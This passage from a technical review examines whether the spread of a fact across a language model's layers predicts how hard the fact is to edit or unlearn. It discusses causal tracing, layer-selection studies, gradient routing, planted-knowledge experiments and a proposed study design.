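This result doesn't show whether concentrated facts are easier to edit than others, because the analysis compares the 74 concentrated facts only with one another. It tests whether edit success at a layer is correlated with the tracing effect at that layer. Suppose every concentrated fact scored 0.99 at each layer but the last, and every other fact scored 0.90. Concentrated facts would be easier to edit, but among the 74, the tracing effect would still predict nothing beyond the edit layer, because all of them would have the same score at each layer. To test whether concentrated facts are easier to edit, we would need to compare the average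 scores of the 74 facts and the other 578, which Hase and colleagues do not report.

The rule may also have selected the wrong facts. With a five-layer tracing window, a fact stored in one layer appears to span five, so it exceeds the rule's four-layer limit. If a fact is split over several neighbouring layers and the answer returns only when all of them are restored, fewer windows contain the whole group, so the peak is narrower and the fact can pass.

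| Neighbouring layers the fact needs | Layers that share the peak | Counts as concentrated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | Yes |

On these assumptions, the rule rejects the most narrowly stored facts and accepts wider ones. A single-layer fact could pass only in the first two or last two layers, which fewer windows cover. Real tracing curves are less regular, so the 74 facts are probably a mixture of narrowly and widely stored ones. But the wider facts in the table are split across layers, and the claim about difficulty mainly concerns duplicated storage. Even comparing the 74 facts with the other 578 might therefore provide little evidence about that claim.

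### Scores close to the maximum

Another problem with the rewrite score is that nearly every edit succeeds. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, partly because Hase and colleagues tuned each method on 100 facts to score high but no higher than 99%. They note that the methods could easily have exceeded that limit.

The average score is 0.99, so concentrated facts could score only slightly higher than the rest. If all 74 concentrated facts had scored a perfect 1, the other 578 would have averaged 0.989, a difference of 0.011. If scores vary between facts by about 0.073, the typical error mentioned above, the standard error of that difference is about 0.009. Even the largest possible advantage would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

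The same arithmetic shows that ROME also works on facts with broad tracing curves when tested on the edited prompt. Whatever the 74 facts scored, the other 578 must have averaged at least about 0.989 at layer 6. If spread makes facts harder to edit, the difficulty must show up elsewhere, such as in reworded prompts, damage to other facts, or the size of the change the edit needs.

Hase and colleagues ran the same regressions on the paraphrase and neighborhood scores, and on the average of all three. These are the results for ordinary ROME edits.

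| | Edit layer | Tracing effect | Both | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Paraphrase score | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Neighborhood score | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 37.1% |

The paraphrase score is a much better test than the rewrite score because the edit layer explains only 28% of the variance in paraphrase scores, leaving plenty for differences between facts to explain. Tracing explains another 2.4 points, which is more than for the rewrite score but still very little. Almost all the variation in the neighborhood score is between edits at the same layer, as we would expect if damage depends mainly on which other facts overlap with the edited one.

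How widely a fact is stored can't explain all of the unexplained variance, because some of it comes from the new answers, from how familiar the facts are, and from CounterFact's odd paraphrases. But the regressions included only the tracing effect at the edited layer, which is little guide to how many other layers a fact uses. A measure of spread could account for much of the remaining 70% of the variance in the paraphrase score, or for none of it.

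The average of the three scores also tended to be slightly lower when the tracing effect was stronger. This may be because tracing peaks are usually higher for facts that a model predicts with high confidence, and those facts may be harder to replace on reworded prompts.

### One layer for every fact

If the best layer to edit varies from fact to fact, then choosing a layer for each fact should work much better than using the same layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured the difference in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited each fact at every layer of three models, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and compared each fact's own best layer with the "golden layer", the single layer that had the best average. The table shows the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly.

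| | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiRecent | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one layer for all | 99.9% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, best layer for each | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, one layer for all | 96.7% | 99.95% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, best layer for each | 96.9% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Gemma3-12B, one layer for all | 97.6% | 100% | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, best layer for each | 99.97% | 100% | 99.9% | 93.0% |

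Choosing a layer for each fact improved results by at most 2.3 points on the three datasets of short facts. On WikiBio, where the new answers are long biographical passages, the gain was 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma3, but only 0.9 in LLaMA2. On a fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the difference was statistically significant only in GPT-2 XL.

Even these gains overstate how much the best layer varies between facts. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and taking the best of 48 results raises the score by chance alone. If every edit had a 90% chance of success at each layer, independently of the other layers, any fixed layer would score 90%. Choosing the best layer for each fact would score almost 100%, even though no fact had a preferred location. The per-fact scores are therefore an upper limit on what a method for choosing layers could achieve.

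On WikiBio, edits to GPT-2 XL at the golden layer missed 17.4% of the tokens. Editing each passage at its own best layer still missed 11.0%, so most of the misses remained even with the best choice of layer. Wide storage could cause these remaining misses, since R-ROME changes only one layer at a time, but so could the length of the passages or the number of unfamiliar names in them.

Edits often worked almost equally well at several layers. On CounterFact, Gemma3 scored 99.4% at layer 8 and 100% at layer 35. This is easier to explain if edits override the old answer than if they have to reach the place where the model stores it.

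The best layer to edit also depends on which score is used. In GPT-2 XL, edits to the last layer disturbed other facts least on all five datasets, presumably because those edits had very little effect overall.

### Choosing the layer from gradients

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues developed a shortcut called layer gradient analysis. A gradient lists how much the model's error on an answer would change with each weight. For every layer $L$, the method calculates the gradient $g_L$ for the old answer and $g'_L$ for the new one, multiplies them together, and adds up the results over a sample of facts:

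$$\phi_L = \sum_{\text{facts}} g_L^{\top} g'_L.$$

It excludes layers with extreme values, then selects the layer with the highest total. A layer scores well when its weights strongly affect both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions.

Datta and colleagues compared this method with causal tracing and with the average of three random layers. The overall score combines success on the edited prompt, rewordings, unrelated questions and follow-on questions. The overall scores on zsRE were as follows.

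| | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Tracing beat random choice in all three models. This modestly supports the location claim, but random layers include late ones where editing works badly, so tracing may help mainly by avoiding them. Tracing also wasn't better on every measure, since in Gemma3 the layer it chose scored 70.4% on rewordings, compared with 76.9% for the random layers.

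The mathematical argument for the gradient method is weaker than its results. To a first approximation, the smallest change to layer $L$ that lowers the error on the new answer by $\delta$ has size

$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert g'_L \rVert}.$$

Datta and colleagues show that this change must be small whenever $\phi_L$ is high. But the expression depends only on the new answer's gradient, so by this argument the best layer would be the one where that gradient is largest, regardless of the old answer.

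On WikiBio, this simpler rule did exactly as well as the full method in LLaMA2 and Gemma3, but much worse in GPT-2 XL, where its overall score was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for the full method. In that model, at least, knowing which layers affected the old answer helped. Neither version measures spread, because both add up the gradients over many facts to choose one layer for all of them.

### Agreement between average maps

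Some studies from 2026 find a closer match between where tracing locates facts and where editing works best, mostly by comparing averages. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through two diffusion models and measured its success on 500 CounterFact facts at each position. Tracing and editing both gave their strongest results in the early-to-middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token.

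Across layers, the rank correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working in much later layers. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and only 62% at the first.

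The correlation of 0.98 shows that layers with a high average tracing effect also have a high average success rate, which is compatible with the near-zero correlations that Hase and colleagues found. Both results could occur if the early-to-middle layers are a good place to add information about any subject, but the best layer for a particular fact is unrelated to that fact's own tracing curve. The diffusion study couldn't have detected a link between individual facts and edits, because it traced one set of facts and edited another.

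*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. For spoken facts, tracing selected layers 27 to 29 of the audio encoder for both the subject's first word and its last. Edits based on the first word, which had the stronger effect, scored higher overall. For text, edits based on the subject's last word did better. These results again compare averages for a few settings.

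Two other methods choose layers separately for each input. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, edited facts in models that answer questions about images. Their method measures how much each MLP layer increases the log-probability of the new answer, by converting the vector at the end of the prompt into probabilities before and after the layer. It then edits the layers in the upper half of the network with the largest increases. They compared this method with two fixed choices of layers.

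| | Last three layers | Layers chosen by tracing | Layers chosen for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 94.8% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Rewordings | 93.1% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Related questions about the image | 70.9% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Unrelated questions about the image | 19.8% | 17.4% | 19.7% |

Tracing improved the answers to related questions by about 4 points compared with using the last three layers, and choosing layers for each input added about 1 more. But choosing layers for each input was 2 points worse than tracing on rewordings, so the benefit is small and mixed. The method looks for layers that already promote the new answer, so the benefit also isn't evidence about where the model stores the old fact.

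*HiEdit* (2026) describes a method that learns which layers to change for each edit. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, it consistently did better than choosing layers at random, especially at leaving other facts unchanged and preserving earlier edits. In a sample of 32 facts, it tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases. But it chose some layers, such as layer 13, for more than 88% of 2,000 facts. A fixed set of layers might therefore have done nearly as well, which a comparison with random layers can't rule out.

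Another reply to Hase and colleagues is that they used the wrong kind of localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods based on a component's effect on the output tend to find the parts that extract a fact, while the useful place to edit is where the model first looks it up. After edits there, the old knowledge was less likely to come back in another format. Location could matter in this way even though tracing fails to predict the rewrite score, because an edit can score close to 100% on the original prompt and still leave the old knowledge easy to recover with a different one.

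The diffusion models also allow a rough comparison of difficulty, because their low tracing peaks may mean that recall is more distributed. When the new answer was a single token, edits to LLaDA succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 98% for LLaMA-3-8B, and edits to Dream succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. The lower success rates fit the claim that more distributed facts are harder to edit, but the differences are small.

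With four-token answers, the gap was much larger. Success fell to 27% in LLaDA and 34% in Dream, but stayed at 89% in LLaMA and 95% in Qwen. Most of this gap came from how MEMIT optimised the edit rather than from distributed recall. A diffusion model fills in a long answer over several steps, and MEMIT had optimised the edit only for the first step, when the whole answer was still masked. Optimising it for partly filled answers as well raised success to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream, although the edits still changed the same layers.

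## Whether confining knowledge to one part of a model makes it easier to change

Facts that differ in how widely a model stores them usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation between spread and editing difficulty can't show that spread causes the difficulty. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a model on the same data, make one store a fact in a few layers and the other in many, and apply the same edit to both. No experiment seems to have done exactly this, but several research groups have controlled, or at least known, where a model stores some of its knowledge.

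Most of them removed knowledge instead of rewriting it. Removing a model's knowledge of biology only requires making the model bad at biology. Editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome requires making it give that particular answer without changing what it says about the tower's height or architect. A method that cleanly removes a whole subject may therefore not work for editing a single fact.

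Most of the experiments also confined knowledge to a few weights, not a few layers. If a training method reserves 2% of the neurons in every layer for biology, the model's knowledge of biology is stored in a small share of its weights but spread across every layer.

### Editing facts that have their own address

The models with an addressable memory in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* come closest to giving each fact a single location. The memory consists of 128 small MLPs, called experts. The model uses the memory three times while processing a prompt, and each time a router picks two experts and weights their outputs. The training data contained about 40,000 invented facts and two-step questions that combine them. The training did not specify which expert to use for which fact, but afterwards a single expert received 93% to 98% of the router's weight for a typical fact.

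That expert matters for recall. When the experimenters suppressed it every time the model read the memory, recall fell to an average of 17%, ranging from 2% to 46% across training runs. Suppressing a different expert made no difference. The model also used the same expert whether a question asked for the fact directly or needed it as the second of two steps.

However, the model still recalled 33% of the facts with the whole memory switched off, so the rest of the network had stored some of them too. These copies don't seem to have interfered with editing. For facts the model knew with high confidence, changing one row of weights in the right expert always produced the new answer, and the model then answered 98.9% of the related two-step questions correctly.

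The main experiment compared four models, with and without the memory. Two were ordinary 12-layer transformers and two were looped transformers, which run the same three layers four times. The table shows how often a successful edit carried over to two-step questions, averaged over five training runs, with the range in brackets.

| | No memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.4% (0–3.3%) | 81.0% (71.3–95.5%) |
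| Looped transformer | 12.9% (3.9–29.7%) | 86.3% (77.8–91.9%) |

The memory made a large difference to carry-over but didn't make the edit any easier. Both models without a memory gave the new answer to the direct question after every edit, while the looped model with a memory did so about 90% of the time on the same facts. This fits the toy example, where how widely a fact is stored matters little for the edited prompt but much more for other prompts.

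But it isn't clear that spread caused the difference. No one measured how widely the models without a memory stored their facts. The ordinary transformer also failed on two-step questions it hadn't seen in training, so it had probably memorised the two-step answers it got right. Editing the first step would not change a memorised answer. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* attributes the memory's advantage to having a place that an edit can change and that later steps read again, which is different from storing facts narrowly.

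One further comparison varied how widely a fact was stored. In a version with 13 experts instead of 128, a fact no longer fitted in one expert and spread into about two others. Carry-over fell from 86% to 78%, and direct success from about 90% to 84%, although the results of individual runs overlapped. Both declines are consistent with the claim that widely stored facts are harder to change. However, each expert also had to hold about 3,077 facts instead of 312, so the overlap between facts increased along with the spread and could explain the whole decline. The experts are also alternatives at the same point in the network, so the comparison does not test the effect of spreading a fact across successive layers.

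The leakage into other facts in the same expert also depends on how many rows the edit changes. Changing only the most active of the expert's 320 rows altered 6% to 30% of those facts. Changing all 320 rows altered 78% to 92% of them and made the edit no more successful.

### Training a subject into reserved weights

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of these changes. The model reads each text as usual, but a mask sets some of the resulting weight adjustments to zero, so that texts about a chosen subject can change only a chosen part of the network. If the model's knowledge of the subject ends up there, deleting that part should remove it.

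Cloud and colleagues tried to confine knowledge of virology to one part of a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed the updates from 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "COVID", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion initially did more damage on ordinary text than on biology. The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text. A little more training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After the team tried to restore the biology by retraining on two examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text.

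The gap was almost as large when Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had learned more about virology than those words. The researchers call this absorption. Once some neurons become useful for virology, they also help to predict unrouted virology texts, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Later versions did less damage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced selective gradient masking and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Biology articles could change only these parts. They switched the reserved parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights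 to zero.

The loss of general ability was equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training computation. At any given level of general ability, the model was worse at biology than models trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles. This is presumably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which the reserved weights absorbed.

The biology was also hard to bring back. With further training on a mixture of biology and other articles, the model took 350 steps to regain the ordinary model's performance on biology. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal vectors on a chosen subject, took only 50. However, the models differed both in how they had stored biology and in how the experimenters removed it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of storage. A model trained without any articles on biology or closely related subjects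 also took 350 steps. The simplest explanation is that the remaining weights had never learned much biology, whereas RMU left most of it in place.

This experiment fits poorly with the claim that more widely stored knowledge is harder to change. The weights reserved for biology were in every layer, so biology knowledge was stored as widely as possible, measured by the number of layers. It was still easy to remove because the experimenters knew where all of it was and those weights did little else.

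Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled up the idea to models with as many as 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject beside the MLP in every layer, and switches off the module when the subject isn't wanted. Each score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, story topics with their modules switched on scored 0.95, and the general stories scored 0.94. Stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with their module switched off. A separate model trained without that topic scored 0.65 on it, so GRAM removed the topic slightly more thoroughly.

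The main practical difficulty is labelling, since someone has to identify the texts about each subject. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data for an 800-million-weight model, the score on the unwanted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which leaves every unlabelled text in the training data. GRAM's modules also resisted retraining better than a conventional unlearning method did.

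None of this involved rewriting a fact, and confinement might make that harder. Biology supplied 3.7% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment but had only 1.6% of the MLP neurons. If the amount of knowledge grows in proportion to the text, each reserved neuron had to store more than twice as much as each of the others. Someone changing a fact about frogs would then have few weights to consider, but that fact would overlap more with facts about newts.

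Roland and colleagues mention a method by Ghosal and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to the level of single facts. It uses sparse masks to place many individual facts in weights that can later be deleted. The method still deletes facts rather than editing them, but the same masks could be used to vary how many layers each fact occupies.

### The same unlearning method on differently organised models

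To find out whether a model's organisation makes unlearning easier, experimenters need to keep the unlearning method fixed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, with selective gradient masking switched on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, rather than deleting the reserved weights. The methods used no information about which weights were reserved.

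They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, one of them RMU, models that had used masking for at least 60% of training lost only about a quarter as much of their other knowledge as the model trained without it. With the third method, the model trained without masking lost 1.3 times as much other knowledge as the masked models, but the results overlapped.

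This is the best evidence so far that changing how a model stores knowledge can change how hard that knowledge is to remove. But Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement rather than how widely the knowledge was spread. They calculated the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for biology articles and those for other articles. The two groups moved apart as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. The difficulty of unlearning mostly fell into two clusters, separated by the same jump.

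Entanglement is close to the sharing of directions described earlier under key overlap, so the result supports shared directions as an explanation of difficulty more than it supports spread. The reserved weights were in all 16 layers of every masked model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models, so entanglement may not be responsible for the result.

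### Does it help to change the weights that hold the knowledge?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the location claim in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by adding the knowledge to a model themselves. They used 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors, a tenth of which the model would later have to forget. The experiment had three steps.

1. They trained the whole model on the nine-tenths to be kept.
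2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors from the model's MLP layers (the columns of $W$ in the key-value reading) and trained the model on the remaining tenth, changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn that tenth, changing either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

Unlearning involves a trade-off between forgetting and damage to other knowledge, so Lee and colleagues scored the whole trade-off. Higher scores mean more forgetting with less damage. The table gives the average scores over five runs for four unlearning methods.

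| | LLaMA3.1-8B, true region | LLaMA3.1-8B, other region | OLMo2-7B, true region | OLMo2-7B, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true region did better in four of the eight comparisons, and no difference was statistically significant. One possible objection is that these methods are mostly based on the model's output and aren't designed specifically to restore the planted vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore tried training each MLP layer to reproduce the outputs it had before the model learned the unwanted facts. Changing the other region achieved this about as well as changing the true one.

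We would expect this result if a change in one place can override knowledge stored in another. It is more direct evidence than the comparisons with causal tracing, because nobody had to estimate where the knowledge was. But it compares two places to make a change, not two widths of storage. A random tenth of all value vectors will include some from every layer, so both regions were extremely wide.

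Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset, divided the people into six groups, and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text in the same training run could change all the weights. They then tried to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

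The table shows results for three existing methods on email addresses in the smaller model, and for an "oracle" that could change only the weights assigned to the groups to be forgotten. Accuracy is the share of the answer's tokens that the model still gets right. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right region shows more sign of unlearning than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance.

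| | Accuracy on details to forget | Accuracy on details to keep | Precision of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | near chance |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | near chance |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit, the only knowledge-editing method here, couldn't separate the two sets of people, because stronger settings lowered accuracy on both almost equally. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on personal details of people outside both sets and asked for each forgotten email address up to 200 times. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses, which suggests the oracle had erased them more thoroughly.

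The oracle didn't always do better than the other methods. In the smaller model, accuracy on phone numbers was still 6.3% after unlearning with the oracle, compared with 1.5% for MemFlex and 1.7% for SimNPO. SimNPO was also as resistant as the oracle to leaking numerical details. More importantly, the oracle used a different unlearning procedure from the other methods, and Boglioni and colleagues didn't test that procedure on an equally large region in the wrong place. Without such a control, which Lee and colleagues did have, we can't tell how much of the oracle's advantage came from the location.

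The two results may be compatible, because the planted regions held different things. Lee and colleagues first trained the whole model on the authors it was meant to remember, so the planted region also held knowledge of them, and changing it was as risky as changing any other. In *LACUNA*, the people to be remembered had separate weights, so an unlearning method that stayed inside the right region could hardly affect what the model knew about them. If this explains the difference, knowing where a fact is stored helps only when the same weights hold little else that matters.

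*LACUNA* also shows that the choice of weights matters little when a model first learns a fact. Random individual weights and random sets of whole neurons and attention heads stored the details about equally well. The number of weights mattered more, since neither model could memorise the details reliably with 1% or 2% of them. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

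Boglioni and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that also planted knowledge in known weights. In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia made selected neurons memorise particular passages by training only those neurons, to check whether methods for locating memorised text could find those neurons. The benchmark didn't test unlearning, and it lacked the ordinary text that *LACUNA* mixed in to keep the rest of the model working normally.

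### Training only some of the layers

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) did restrict learning by layer. They used LoRA to teach 25 invented facts to Llama-3.1-8B, placing the added matrices either in all 32 layers or in a block of eight. In the table, "learned" is accuracy on direct and reworded questions, and "extended" is accuracy on questions that used the fact in a new way.

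| | Learned | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late layers | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All layers | 89.6% | 82.0% |

Late layers were the best of the three blocks, which is surprising given that ROME and MEMIT work best in early and middle layers. LoRA differs from those methods, though, because it can change attention as well as the MLP layers and doesn't aim its changes at the subject's last token. Late layers also did better than early ones on the extended questions in four other models.

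Training all the layers taught the facts much better than training any one block, but it also made the model more likely to apply them where they didn't belong. On questions that tested for this, the model scored 24 points higher when only the late block was trained than when all the layers were. So writing a fact into many layers may make it more useful but also more likely to be misapplied.

These facts were new, so the model had no old answers to replace. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how widely an editor should write a fact, but it didn't test whether a widely stored answer is harder to replace. A second round of training that replaced each invented fact, with the same edit for the eight-layer and 32-layer versions, would have come much closer to testing this.

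### From arranged models to ordinary ones

When confining knowledge made it easier to remove, it usually also separated that knowledge from everything else. In an ordinary pretrained model, a fact might depend on a single MLP layer without being separate, because that layer is also used for thousands of other facts and training didn't reserve any of its weights for that one fact. So we shouldn't expect such a fact to be as easy to remove as biology was from the Wikipedia model.

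Shilov and colleagues could easily delete biology from all 16 layers at once because they knew which weights to delete. Someone editing an ordinary model doesn't know which weights hold a fact, and may miss some copies if the fact is stored in several layers. Wide storage could therefore make a fact harder to edit because the editor has to find every copy, even if the copies are no harder to change once found. This wouldn't affect ROME on the edited prompt, but it might on other prompts.

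The evidence that widely stored facts are harder to change in ordinary models is therefore weak. The best support here is the better carry-over in models with an addressable memory and the small decline when facts spilled over into more experts, but in both cases something else changed too. Lee and colleagues warn that knowledge planted in a fixed region may not behave like knowledge from unrestricted training, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store facts in such compact regions.

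## A study that would test whether spread predicts editing difficulty

No published study appears to measure how widely a model stores each fact in a set and then how hard those facts are to edit. Two papers from September 2026 come close. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits one fact at a time in Gemma-2-2B and compares maps of the model's computation before and after the edit to find where the model stored the fact. Because it uses the edit to find the location, it can't test whether the location predicts how well the edit works.

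Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in known sets of weights and then made the model unlearn them. Their score for finding the right set ranked a true location above a false one with probability 0.981. Yet the true location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. One option, a set of added LoRA matrices, worked better for 35 of the 36. This is further evidence against the location claim, but the experiment tested unlearning rather than editing, and it did not vary how widely the model stored a fact.

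In the main part of the missing study, researchers would edit thousands of facts that an ordinary model learned in training, and use statistics to separate the effect of spread from the effects of whatever varies with it. In a smaller part, they would plant facts in a small model so that they could choose at random which facts to store widely.

### Choosing facts and new answers

OLMo2-7B would be a good first model to test because its training data is public, so researchers can count how often each fact appears in it. They should then repeat the study on a second model, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

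The study should use facts that the model completes correctly under at least five plain rewordings. If the model fails on a rewording before an edit, failing on it afterwards is no evidence of a weak edit. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows, with facts about countries, that a model can hold a fact and still fail on some wordings. A model that had learned the facts only from statements could not give the answers when the prompt was a list. When the experimenters copied in the vector from the end of an unrelated sentence, "The weather today is", the model gave the right answer about 99% of the time, while a random vector of the same length never worked. The model had therefore stored the facts, but the list did not trigger recall.

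The study should use old and new answers that are each one token long, because longer answers are harder to insert. It should also leave out prompts that open with a one-token subject, because a few extreme cases could dominate any average of edit size. When *KnowledgeDebugger* used ROME on such a prompt to change China's location to Antarctica, the model's perplexity rose fifty-fold and the size of the weight change was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range.

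Each fact needs three new answers of the right type, such as three other cities, with similar probabilities before the edit (say, between 0.0001 and 0.0003). Using three answers also shows how consistent the difficulty is, since a fact that is hard to edit should be hard to change to any of them.

Matching new answers on probability makes them stronger alternatives for better-known facts. Suppose the new answer's probability is 0.0002. If the old answer has 0.99, the new one holds 2% of the remaining probability, but if the old answer has 0.5, it holds only 0.04%. To check whether this matters, researchers could repeat the analysis with new answers matched on their share of the remaining probability.

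### Measuring spread before any edit

The study would measure spread in two ways, both in the unedited model at the subject's last token. The first is the effective number of layers. Researchers would calculate it once by restoring single MLP outputs and once by removing them, because split and duplicated storage give opposite results in those two experiments.

The second is Hochman and colleagues' path search, repeated for every possible limit on where a path can end. For each fact, the study should record the length of the shortest path and how many of the paths have no layer in common. A long shortest path suggests split storage, while several separate paths suggest duplicated storage.

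Single-layer effects are small and noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With a fast approximation based on gradients, the variation often exceeded the average. They treat this variation as a problem because they want one map of the connections for a whole task. This study could examine the variation itself, provided that the same facts appear widely stored under every wording.

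Averaging over wordings makes the measure more reliable. If one wording has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ wordings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

If one wording has a reliability of 0.25, three wordings would give 0.5 and twelve 0.8. Méloux and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and with different amounts of noise to see whether the results hold.

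The study is computationally feasible. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that causal tracing needs a separate run for every token at every layer. Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one GPU to trace 652 facts in GPT-J, or 66 seconds per fact. At that rate, tracing 3,000 facts with five wordings each would take eleven or twelve days. Tracing only the subject's last token in a ten-token prompt would cut this to a little over one day, though the path search would add to it.

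### Using one method at one layer

Every edit should use the same method at the same layer and start from a fresh copy of the model so that edits can't interfere with each other. R-ROME is suitable because it changes only one layer.

If researchers chose a different layer for each fact, differences between layers could look like differences between facts. *LSTMem* (2026) trained the same facts into one of three blocks of eight layers, each with 835,584 adjustable weights. From the shallow block to the deep one, recall of the new facts improved, but damage to existing facts grew sharply. The middle block had the best overall score. The proposed study should therefore choose one edit layer using a separate set of facts, then repeat the edits at a second layer to check that the results don't depend on the choice.

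### Outcomes that leave room for differences

Nearly every ROME edit succeeds on the edited prompt, so the rewrite score can't distinguish easy facts from hard ones. It would be better to measure how large a change each edit needs to reach the same level of success. Researchers could limit how far ROME may move the edit layer's output, then raise the limit in small steps until the new answer's probability reaches 0.9.

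The size of the resulting weight change is the product of two factors:

$$\lVert W'-W\rVert = \lVert v_*-Wk_*\rVert \times \frac{\lVert C^{-1}k_*\rVert}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The first factor is the change in the layer's output. The second depends only on the subject's key and on how other facts use the same directions. In the earlier example with two-number keys, the factors are 2.83 and 0.82, and the weight change is 2.33. Without protection for the neighbours, the second factor would be 0.71. Researchers should record both factors, because if they recorded only the total weight change, they could mistake overlap for an effect of spread.

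With all edits stopped at the same probability, four further outcomes show what else each edit did.

The paraphrase score should use the plain rewordings that the model passed before the edit. Researchers should also record the new answer's log-probability, as Ge and colleagues did, because it still distinguishes edits whose probabilities are all close to 1.

**Return of the old answer.** Cao and colleagues tested edits with two prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. One contains only a claim that the answer must be something else, and the other includes the old fact. The first is the better test because a model that returns to the old answer can't be copying it from the prompt. The study should also compare the old answer with other answers of the same type. If doubt makes every other city more probable by the same factor, the return of "Paris" isn't evidence that the old fact had a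 special advantage.

Tests of related facts should include follow-on questions that the unedited model can answer, and should separately count wrong answers that repeat the old fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds a harder test, which turns the edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asks the model whether it is true. An edit that only makes "English" more likely won't help, because the correct response is "true".

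The study should also check whether an edit changes how the model treats the subject's other properties. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write five short texts about each subject, then measured how much less predictable those texts became for the edited model. This score should rise if the Eiffel Tower edit also makes the model treat the tower as a restaurant.

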